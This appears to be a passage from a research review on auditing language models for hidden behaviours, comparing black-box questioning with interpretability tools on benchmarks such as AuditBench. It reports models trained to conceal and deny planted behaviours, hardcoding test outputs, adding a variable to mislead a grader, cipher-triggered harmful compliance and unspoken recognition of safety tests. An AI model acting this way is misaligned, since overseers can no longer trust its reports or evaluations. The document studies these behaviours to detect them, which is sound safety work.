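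This scoring is generous because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to flag a harmless model.

### What the agent found

These are the results from the latest version of the benchmark for ordinary chat, the tools that use only outputs and the weakest white-box tool:

| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
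|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a text that lacks the usual chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's reply. The three best tools had a second language model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, following any hint from the agent, and then showed the agent all the replies. Petri is an automated auditor that turns short scenario descriptions into long conversations with the target.

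The order of the top three is uncertain because the 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours. With 64 runs per behaviour, the design effect is 1 + 63ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs on the same behaviour. If ρ were 0.3, the 896 runs would be equivalent to about 45 independent ones, too few to distinguish 58.0 percent from 51.6 percent.

The agent also tried five white-box tools: SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering vector. They helped only on the easiest targets, the document-trained models that had not been through KTO, where the agent averaged 46.9 percent across the five tools, compared with 40.2 percent using chat alone. On transcript-trained models without KTO, it averaged about 34 percent with or without the tools. On models that had been through KTO, the tools lowered the agent's average by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for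 transcript-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the steering strengths and filters by testing them on 12 of the models, none of which had been through KTO, so the settings may have suited models without KTO better.

The success of the best black-box tools also depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. Text completion found the behaviour in 86.6 percent of runs on document-trained models without KTO and 82.6 percent on those with it. Its average on transcript-trained models must have been about 31 percent, since the overall figure of 58.0 percent is an average over four equal groups. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 can easily write another, and training it to deny things as an assistant does little to prevent this. A real model that develops a tendency by accident may not have been trained on any documents describing it.

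On transcript-trained models that had also been trained with KTO, no black-box or white-box tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat alone. Shenoy and colleagues note that in an earlier auditing game, both kinds of method failed entirely to find some concealed behaviour.

AuditBench does not show that outputs contain more information than internals. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle gave the agent results only for 50 general questions fixed in advance, whereas the best black-box tools could generate new prompts on any subject the agent suggested. If a model behaves oddly only with Anthropic's researchers, a general question about its goals may not activate anything relevant. The SAE also came from the original Llama rather than the altered models, a weakness it shared with the SAEs in *Pando*.

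### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They gave the tool's output to a language model that knew the hidden behaviour and asked whether the output pointed towards it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which did not know the behaviour in advance.

When the agent had text completion without generated prompts, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs. In document-trained models, it found the behaviours in only about 15 percent of runs, although generated prompts exposed them reliably. With prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway, which did not push the target to say anything new. Generated prompts give no deeper access to the model, but they ensure that many different things are tried. Similarly, Sawyer found in psychology that how evidence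 is collected matters separately from how it is combined.

Two other tools lowered the agent's success on the easiest group of models, Petri by 5 points and honesty steering by 11. Summaries of Petri's conversations distracted the agent, which questioned the target only about a third as often after reading them as it did with chat alone. In half of the runs where it read the summaries, it used its questions to test ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised with chat alone. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours do. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have.

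The agent could have relevant evidence and still fail to identify the behaviour. One model solved impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the right output only for the test cases, then presented this as a complete solution. The SAE showed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the right subject, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. It also misread black-box evidence. Another model became increasingly excited during a conversation, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery.

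Each score reflects both the tool and the agent using it, so a better agent could change how the tools rank. The agent was a fairly weak investigator by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful packaging of tools may matter less as agents improve.

### Similar totals, different behaviours

Petri scored slightly lower overall than chat alone, but the two were good at finding different behaviours. One planted behaviour was to agree with users even when they were wrong. The agent found it in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and in 17 with chat alone. Another was to withhold information from users who might harm animals, which it found in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone. Each tool misses much of what the other finds, even though their totals for the two behaviours are almost the same, at 78 and 77 out of 128.

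White-box and black-box tools differ in this way too, though AuditBench has few cases in which only a white-box tool succeeds. One document-trained model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this behaviour in one of 16 runs. SAE features about AI governance and regulation raised the number to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14. But prefilling and text completion with generated prompts each reached 15, so an auditor with those tools would have had little need to look inside the model.

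None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. User sampling with generated prompts revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both without KTO. When the target had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then introduced itself as an employee of different AI companies and saw that the replies changed. The messages the target wrote showed when the behaviour appears, so the target never had to describe it.

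### Rebuilding the honesty tool

Steering towards honesty was the least successful tool in AuditBench, but a new version is among the most successful. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) changed both the steering direction and how it is applied.

The original direction came from a single pair of conversations, identical except that one ended with an honest reply and the other with a dishonest one. Herbster and colleagues instead used 50 scenarios in which the model had supposedly made a mistake, such as overlooking a security hole while reviewing code, and the affected user asked about it. They collected honest and dishonest answers written by the model itself, fitted a linear classifier to separate the activations for the two kinds of answer, and used the classifier's weights as the new direction.

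The original tool added the same vector to the activations at every token. The new one leaves a token alone if its activations are already on the honest side of the classifier's boundary. If v is the direction, with length 1, and h is the list of activations, then ρ = h · v measures how far the token lies in the honest direction. When ρ is below the boundary m, one version of the tool replaces h with

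h + (s − ρ)v

which moves the token to a fixed target, s. If the boundary is 2 and the target is 6, a token at 1 moves to 6 and a token at 3 stays where it is. A second version moves each token by an amount proportional to its distance below the boundary, so that tokens just below it hardly change.

With the new tool, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 83 to 91 percent of runs on document-trained models, compared with 35 to 39 percent with the original tool and 42 to 44 percent with no steering. Herbster and colleagues credit both changes but did not test them separately on AuditBench. Their results on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, suggest that the new vector mattered more. Adding it to every token raised the share of honest answers from 53.6 to 77.1 percent, while the two selective versions reached 81.2 and 75.5 percent.

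Researchers have debated for about two years whether steering works at all. Here, changing the training examples and method more than doubled its success, though the basic idea stayed the same. *Pando* warned that careless questioning can make a white-box tool look good by comparison, and the reverse can also happen. Much of the case against honesty steering in AuditBench seems to have rested on the results of one poor vector.

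The new tool's advantage over questioning is less clear. In the latest version of the benchmark, text completion with generated prompts found the behaviour in 83 to 87 percent of runs on document-trained models, so the best tool of each kind does about equally well on those models. Herbster and colleagues did not test the transcript-trained models, on which almost every other tool did poorly.

### Training a model to report on itself

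Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters, which also appeared in April 2026, take the more direct approach of making a model describe what it has learned. On AuditBench, an agent with an adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best white-box tool.

The 59 percent is probably not comparable with the 58.0 percent for text completion, because Shenoy and colleagues appear to have used an earlier version of the benchmark. In that version, some models trained with KTO continued past the end of their answers and invented a reply from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues found such replies in about a fifth of 11,060 transcripts, nearly all of them from KTO models. They traced the problem to the training data, where on average 11 percent of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's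 answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The success rate for ordinary chat fell from about 37 percent in March to 35.5 percent. The adapter was 6 points ahead of the next-best tool on the old models, but these figures don't show whether it would still lead on the retrained ones.

Adapters produce false reports as well as true ones. At least some of the adapter's descriptions were correct for 50 of the 56 models, even though the models had been trained to deny their behaviour. But when Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to the original Llama, which had no planted behaviour, many of the behaviours it reported came from the adapter's own training. They had added a training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones, which reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. AuditBench hardly penalises false reports, since the agent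 has ten guesses and can check them in conversation. False reports would matter much more to a company that wanted to know whether a model had any hidden behaviour.

The adapter also had mixed success on a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 auditing game. Over 100 general questions, it made the model admit to 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without an adapter. It never made the model say that it was trying to please reward models, so an auditor would have learned about some of the biases but not the reason for them.

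In another test, nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally with ordinary text. Someone checking their training data would have seen only harmless or encrypted examples. A language model turned the adapter's reports into five guesses about each target, and at least one guess was right 57.8 percent of the time. The reports said that the models would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher, perhaps because it had appeared only in the users' messages during training.

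The adapter seems to let models report knowledge that they already have in a usable form. When Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter on a 14-billion-parameter model with a single learned vector, added at one layer, the model described itself correctly 2.4 times as often as with no adapter. Such a small change could hardly teach a model facts about itself. So training a model to deny a behaviour can make asking about it useless without removing the model's knowledge of it.

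Training an adapter requires hundreds of models with known behaviours, which the adapter can easily memorise. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) made more training examples by averaging the weights of two models, which produces a model with something of both behaviours. An adapter trained only on the 520 original models performed best after about 300 steps and then got slightly worse, while one also trained on averaged models kept improving. On AuditBench, the share of answers that correctly named the hidden behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 31 percent, which implies a rise from about 15 to 20 percent.

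These figures, which look much worse than 59 percent, measure something else. Boëlle and colleagues used the benchmark's smaller, 14-billion-parameter models and counted individual answers to 50 fixed questions. An agent can read all the answers, follow up the promising ones and submit ten guesses, so it may succeed even if most of the answers are wrong.

The gain also varied, from 7.3 points on transcript-trained models that had been through KTO to only 0.4 on document-trained models that had. The agent with the larger models showed the opposite pattern, as text completion worked very well on the document-trained models and poorly on the transcript-trained ones. If this difference holds for models of the same size, adapters and text completion would be useful together, because each would work best where the other is weak.

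### Reading a hidden objective from activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for unspoken awareness of being tested, and also tried them on the model from the 2025 auditing game. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the published game. Depending on the condition, the auditor could talk to the target, read SAE features, read the autoencoder's descriptions of activations or search the training data. The auditor won only if it established that the target knew its habits exploited recognised errors in reward models, so listing the habits was not enough.

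In the hardest condition, the agent had no access to the training data, and the researchers trained the autoencoder and the SAE on general text without the Oxford documents. Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder won 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents without it won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked the model for something like a recipe, noticed unexpected chocolate in the reply and read the descriptions of the activations behind it. Some of these descriptions referred to the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

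Although the autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found, it helped the agent see what they had in common, which the introspection adapter had failed to do on the reconstructed model. For an auditor who wants to know why a model behaves strangely, seeing what the habits have in common may be more useful than a longer list.

Several choices favoured the autoencoder, however. The researchers read activations just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer included descriptions of individual biases but no mention of reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rules from the earlier experiment because they thought those rules gave too little credit to evidence from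 internals. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, then finalised them before grading all the runs.

It is also unclear how much of the autoencoder's output came from the target's activations and how much from what the autoencoder had already learned. It started as a copy of the target, so it inherited what the target had learned from the Oxford documents, even though its own later training left them out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that training the autoencoder drew out the target's latent knowledge. Using a copy in this way is legitimate in an audit, where the company has the model and can copy it. But it means the method works partly by getting a copy to output what the original was trained not to admit, much as an introspection adapter does.

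The autoencoder also improved the agent's chances when the agent could search all the training data. But when the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the Oxford documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoder did not help. Agents did better with this smaller collection than with all the data. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem had arisen in the later stages and searched mainly there, while those with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately.

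## What do internals reveal that questioning misses?

The models in AuditBench denied behaviour that researchers had trained into them. Ordinary models can also leave important things unsaid without being trained to. For example, a model may behave well because it recognises a safety test, but never mention that it did. The test then shows only how the model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

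### Recognising a test

In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests, which made the result less reassuring. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

Asking the model could not have produced this figure, because it can only guess how it would behave if it suspected nothing. Steering removed only part of the suspicion, so the true rate could be higher than 8 percent. It could also be lower, because changing activations can disrupt a model in other ways. Researchers can check for such disruption by subtracting random vectors of the same length and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much.

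Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to look for unspoken recognition of tests in Claude Opus 4.6 across 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the autoencoder describe the activations at each one. A language model then checked the descriptions for references to a test, and a transcript with at least one was counted as showing awareness. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, the model did not blackmail Kyle and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

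By this measure, the model recognised the test in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never said so. It said so in more than 5 percent of transcripts only on the blackmail test, where the autoencoder detected recognition less often than the model stated it. Sampling only fifty tokens from a response of thousands can't fully explain this shortfall, because even the descriptions of tokens right beside the model's remarks about a test didn't mention one.

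The researchers chose 5 percent because the method had flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate for ordinary use could be as high as 14 percent. Even if only one description in 1,000 wrongly referred to a test, those errors alone would flag 4.9 percent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The results for some of the ten evaluations may therefore be noise.

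The measure changed as it should when the researchers made the model more or less likely to suspect a test. Adding a steering vector for test awareness raised it on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged every time, although several of the differences could be due to chance. The measure is therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but a reading of 20 percent does not mean that the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time.

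### Would a follow-up question have been enough?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation might also work. They prefer the autoencoder because a model may combine clues only when questioned, and because it may not answer honestly. They report no results from asking the question, so the paper does not compare the two methods.

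The argument about combining clues implies that asking the model would lead us to overestimate how often it recognised a test. A "no" would still be useful, because if an honest model can't tell that it was in a test even with the whole transcript in front of it, it probably didn't know halfway through.

The autoencoder's descriptions may also include inferences that Claude didn't make. The autoencoder receives only one activation at a time, but the part that writes the descriptions is a language model that started as a copy of Claude. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, one description read "Consistent with swebench task format". Claude's activation may have represented the benchmark, or the autoencoder may have recognised the format itself.

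The argument about honesty is stronger, since a deceptive model has a reason to say no. But researchers have transcripts from known tests and from real use, so instead of trusting the answer, they could train a classifier on the probability of "yes", as in the lie detectors described earlier. This would fail if the model had learned to control that probability, or if it did not connect the question with what it had noticed earlier.

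### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne", as described earlier, ruled out one explanation but didn't suggest a better one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder on five such transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, and counted which languages the descriptions mentioned. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began, often before anything in the prompt pointed to it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model's internal state seemed dominated by the idea that the user was not a native English speaker and really spoke this other language.

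This suggested that someone had translated some of the training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, which would teach a model to look for faint signs of the user's first language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

The idea came from the autoencoder's output, and the training data confirmed it. A search for English prompts with foreign replies would have found the same examples without any interpretability tool, but someone would have had to think of running that search. It is hard to know how often descriptions lead to such good ideas, because researchers are less likely to publish cases that led nowhere.

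In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

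Questioning could test part of this account. If the model relies on its own calculation, it should report the tool's answer when the arithmetic is too hard for it to do alone. But changing the problem would not show when the model detected the discrepancy.

The autoencoder also found unspoken thoughts about grading. In a task that forbade macros, Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's output contained no such reasoning.

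### What fine-tuning changed

People who audit a new version of a model often want to know how it differs from the old one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

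δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before fine-tuning)

where h_j is the list of activations at token j in the middle layer. This is the formula for the class-average probe, with two models in place of two classes.

The researchers translated δ_j into words and also used it as a steering vector. For one model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the differences translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers steered this model, it answered a request for a joke with a method for baking a cake.

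An agent running on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With these results and five chances to question the models, it identified the general subject or aim for 91 percent of them. The best agent without the results did so for 39 percent, although it had 50 chances. The agent with the results gave detailed answers, scoring at least 4 out of 5, for 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent for the agent without them.

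The elicitation confounder may account for part of this gap. The agents without the results could only chat with the models, and 20 of the 33 models had been trained on synthetic documents. Text completion with generated prompts, which worked well on such models in AuditBench, might have done well here too.

The traces are also partly a side effect of how researchers build model organisms. When Minder and colleagues replaced the activations' component along δ_j with the original model's, two of three models became better at predicting unrelated text. This suggests that the models had overfitted, so that their narrow training subject affected how they processed unrelated text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal numbers of both, the agents' average score never exceeded 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces.

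Wang and colleagues found almost no readable traces in models they had trained to give biased answers to medical multiple-choice questions, even though they had not mixed unrelated data into the training. An auditor should therefore not expect this method to work as well on a commercial model with varied training.

### Two comparisons of SAEs with language models

Researchers can also compare two models by their answers to the same prompts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fed the answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counted how often each of its SAE features was active on each model's answers. This method found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models did. As baselines, the paper had a language model read pairs of answers, list the differences and find the most common ones.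 The SAE method found larger differences than the baselines, which cost two to eight times as much.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found no such advantage in quality. Their language-model baseline did about as well as the SAE method and described differences in more useful terms. For example, when a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the baseline reported more tables, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

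Several things had changed between the two studies. Kempf and colleagues improved how the baseline grouped similar differences. They also changed the SAE method, which now received the prompts as well as the answers and produced 40 hypotheses instead of 10. Most of the models they compared were different too. Finally, they scored the hypotheses differently. The earlier kind of score is roughly

f × (2a − 1)

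where f is how often a difference shows up and a is how often it then points to the right model. A difference that shows up in 10 percent of cases and is always right scores 0.1. So does one that shows up every time but is right in only 55 percent of cases. Kempf and colleagues reported f and a separately. With so many changes at once, we can't tell which one removed the SAE's lead.

Neither study shows what access to the target model's internals would add, because the SAE belonged to the model that read the answers. Both methods could find only differences that appeared in the text. Kempf and colleagues tested them on a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman, and both missed the assumption. Gemma never stated it in its answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts, few of which gave it a reason to. Kempf and colleagues think access to Gemma's internals could plausibly have revealed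 the assumption.

### Bias that changed inputs missed

An unspoken assumption about gender matters more when a model makes decisions. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* tested this with 1,000 loan applications. The black-box test changed the applicant's stated gender and measured how much the model's probability of calling the applicant a bad credit risk changed. The white-box test left gender out of the application. It removed any gender signal from the activations, then added λ times a gender vector, with λ running from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The bias score was the slope of the bad-risk probability against λ.

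The researchers later tried another black-box test, in which they gave applicants first names that almost only women or almost only men have. These are the results in percentage points, where a negative number means that the model rated women as safer:

| Model | Steering | Stated gender | First name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
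| Fin-Llama3 8B (finance) | −3.7 | 1.1 | −1.8 |

Changing the stated gender missed most of the bias in Llama and showed the wrong direction of bias in the finance model. Steering exposed the bias, but so did using names to signal gender. A black-box test could therefore find the bias if the auditor thought to use names and chose strongly gendered ones. When the researchers included names that are less clearly male or female, the difference for Llama shrank to −0.5.

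The sizes of the steering and black-box scores are not strictly comparable. A slope gives the change per unit of λ, and the researchers set that unit using texts other than loan applications. The direction of a steering score is therefore more informative than its size.

In a second task, the models decided whether to convict a defendant on the basis of one quoted remark, and the methods gave conflicting results. Steering towards "black" raised the conviction rate in all four models, by 2 to 20 points. Stating that the defendant was black, rather than white, lowered it in all four, by 6 to 15 points. Changing the dialect of the remark had little effect. In the model with the largest steering effect, a steering vector computed from different texts raised the conviction rate by 5 points instead of 20.

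The paper treats the steering results as more reliable because the two vectors always agreed on the direction. But that agreement doesn't show that either vector predicts what happens to real defendants, whose cases would reach the model as text. The models may have learned to answer cautiously when a prompt names a race. In that case, steering would reveal an association that is hidden when the prompt states the race, and an auditor would still need to find realistic text that triggers it.

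Steering did not find bias everywhere. On university admissions and medical questions, both methods mostly found differences below 1 point. Steering hardly changed how much the credit decisions depended on other facts, such as credit history, while adding names changed this more.

An average can hide bias that affects approvals and refusals differently, so *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests them separately. For approved applicants, it steers the model towards "black" if the applicant is white and towards "white" if the applicant is black, then compares how often each change turns an approval into a refusal. It makes the same changes for refused applicants and compares how often each turns a refusal into an approval. If the model treats race symmetrically, the two rates in each comparison should be similar.

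Wang and colleagues tested whether internal tools help an auditor who can already question the model. They audited 163 versions of Llama, each trained to have one of three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. SAE features, honesty steering and a method related to the logit lens all helped the auditor identify this racial bias. But honesty steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale when the bias was towards aggressive treatment for young patients.

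The more often a model's written reasoning openly used the bias, the more successful the auditor was without internal tools (correlation 0.79). Internals therefore have the most room to help when the reasoning leaves out the bias, although they don't always help in those cases.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Questioning also fails when a model almost never produces the output in question. If an output has probability p, the number of samples needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is

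n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is about 3/p when p is small. For an output that occurs once in a million answers, the auditor needs about 3 million samples. Estimating its rate with a standard error of 10 percent of the true value takes about 100/p, or 100 million. Yet a company whose model gives 100 million answers a day would produce this output about 100 times a day.

Gradients can reduce the number of prompts an auditor needs by showing which words in a prompt make the output more likely. Suppose the output always follows one kind of prompt, which makes up one in a million prompts in ordinary use. The auditor uses gradients to generate a set of prompts in which one in 100 is of this kind. About 300 prompts from this set give a 95 percent chance of seeing the output, and about 10,000 are enough to estimate its rate to within 10 percent. Because this kind of prompt is 10,000 times as common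 in the set as in ordinary use, the auditor divides the observed rate by 10,000. In practice, the correction differs from prompt to prompt, and the auditor has to know how likely each prompt is both in the set and in ordinary use.

Another approach is to measure how close the model comes to producing the output. Let m be the score of the dangerous token minus the highest score of any other token. If the software always picks the token with the highest score, the dangerous one appears when m is above zero. Suppose m averages −9.5 over 1,000 ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 2, and the dangerous token never appears. If m follows a normal distribution, zero is 4.75 standard deviations above the average, and the probability of exceeding it is about one in a million. With sampling error, the 1,000 prompts give an estimate between about 0.3 and 3 in a million, whereas estimating the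 probability by counting outputs would take millions of prompts.

This estimate is weak because it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A logistic distribution with the same average and standard deviation looks much like a normal one near the middle, but its thicker tails give a probability of about 180 in a million. Extrapolation can also miss a hidden trigger. The loan model that refuses anyone who has sued a bank might show no sign of this in 1,000 applications that mention no lawsuit, however closely the auditor examines the scores. Internals help most when ordinary prompts bring the model partway towards the rare output, or when an auditor can follow gradients towards the trigger.

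### Does the description come from the model or the text?

A more basic doubt about activation-to-text tools is that their output may reveal nothing about the model beyond the text it has just read. Activations contain a lot of information about that text, so a tool could simply recover it and comment on it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, where they call information privileged if researchers can get it from a model's internals but not by prompting.

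The first tests used a standard set of tasks, such as naming a country's currency from the activations for a text about that country. A tool trained to answer questions about Llama's activations was right 64 percent of the time on average, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. With Ministral, a model of similar size, the copy that saw only the text did better than the tool, at 68 percent compared with 61. High scores on these tasks therefore don't show that a tool gets anything from activations beyond what is in the input text.

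Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target model on their biographies. The tool's own language model had not been trained on these facts, so it could get them only from the target's activations. The tool got none of them right, even though the researchers had confirmed that the target had learned them. In a version with real countries and foods assigned to people at random, the tool's answers were closer to the usual associations with people's names than to what the target had learned.

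Next, the researchers trained the tool's language model, but not the target, on the invented facts. When asked about the target, the tool now gave the correct facts between 12 and 45 percent of the time, depending on the kind of fact. The target had not been trained on any of them, so the tool was attributing information from its own training to the target.

These tests used models with about 8 billion parameters and two early methods, so newer tools may do better. Karvonen and colleagues reported later in 2025 that their activation oracles could recover biographical facts that a target model had learned in fine-tuning and that were absent from the input. But an oracle can still use the question to guess the answer, a weakness Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed in their own versions. Rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 points. An autoencoder receives no question, so its mention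 of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of whether descriptions contain known information. Their better evidence comes from steering the model. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the autoencoder's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time, so the description must have captured something that affects what the model writes.

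The experiments on test awareness support the same conclusion. Steering changed how often the autoencoder's output indicated awareness while the prompts stayed the same, so the output can't have depended only on the prompts.

The autoencoder may still be adding knowledge of its own, as it may have done in the audit of the model that exploited reward models. Because it starts as a copy of the target, its knowledge is good evidence of what the target knows, but weaker evidence of what the target was using at a particular moment. This difference is crucial for test awareness, since a copy of Claude may recognise a benchmark that Claude itself had not noticed. Giving such a copy the text without the activations and asking whether it comes from a test, which is almost the same experiment as the missing follow-up question, would show how much of the reported awareness the text alone can explain.

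## How should interpretability methods be tested against cheap baselines?

Several of the studies described so far did not compare their tool with a simple baseline, which could have shown whether the tool was needed. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, argues that researchers should make such comparisons routinely. The DeepMind team once hoped to reverse-engineer language models almost completely. It now treats that as one of several approaches that might work, and judges its research by whether it helps with practical safety problems.

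### Tasks with checkable answers

The team starts from a long-term goal, such as preventing future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Nobody can study future models, so the team chooses a proxy task, which is a related task on today's models with an answer the team can check. The team might try to find a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, or predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the team that it had come closer to the long-term goal.

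They then try the simplest methods first: prompting, prefilling, reading the model's written reasoning, steering vectors and probes. They recommend spending a few days on these before building anything elaborate. Quick methods give more information per hour, and added complexity brings more settings to tune and more chances for bugs. In the shutdown investigation, the team stopped after reading Gemini's reasoning and changing the prompt, because that had answered the question. What counts as simple depends on the laboratory. A team that already has software for producing attribution graphs can quickly make one as a first step.

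The team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. Researchers had mostly scored SAEs by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations. One such score is

(L_0 − L_SAE) / (L_0 − L)

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, L_SAE is its error when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones, and L_0 is its error when those activations are all zero. If the three errors are 2.0, 2.2 and 10, the SAE scores 97.5 percent. But a rise in error from 2.0 to 2.2 could still make the model behave like a much weaker one, and the score doesn't show what an auditor could do with the features.

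The team found SAE designs that improved this kind of score, but did not learn whether SAEs were useful. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda admits that the team learned little in the first half of 2024. It learned much more once it used SAEs for practical tasks. Besides the disappointing results with SAE probes described earlier, it found that SAEs worked poorly for removing knowledge from models. They were good for finding unexpected explanations. For example, researchers studying invented answers found features that are active when the model recognises a person or thing it knows facts about. Steering with these features made the model invent facts, or claim not to know the answers to simple questions.

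Nanda concludes that SAEs are useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers do know. The steering vector that stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. A single pair doesn't reliably produce a working vector, though, since the unsuccessful honesty vector in AuditBench also came from one.

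### Does keeping score crowd out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, argues that this approach combines the disadvantages of two others. Researchers who use internals need specialised tools and access to the model, but they must compete with black-box methods that need neither. Projects survive if they raise a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The post's example is the natural language autoencoder. No one can tell which part of an activation produced which words of the description, so the tool explains little about the mechanism. Its descriptions can also be false, so it may be a poor safety monitor.

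The complaint about costs is weak if the aim is to catch misbehaving models, because an auditor has to pay those costs too. The worry about understanding is more serious, since a method can raise a score without explaining anything. Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding. For instance, if a single direction in the activations controls refusal, a model should answer harmful requests when researchers remove that direction. According to the post, a proposed method should therefore beat the baselines, and a proposed explanation should make nontrivial predictions that turn out to be right.

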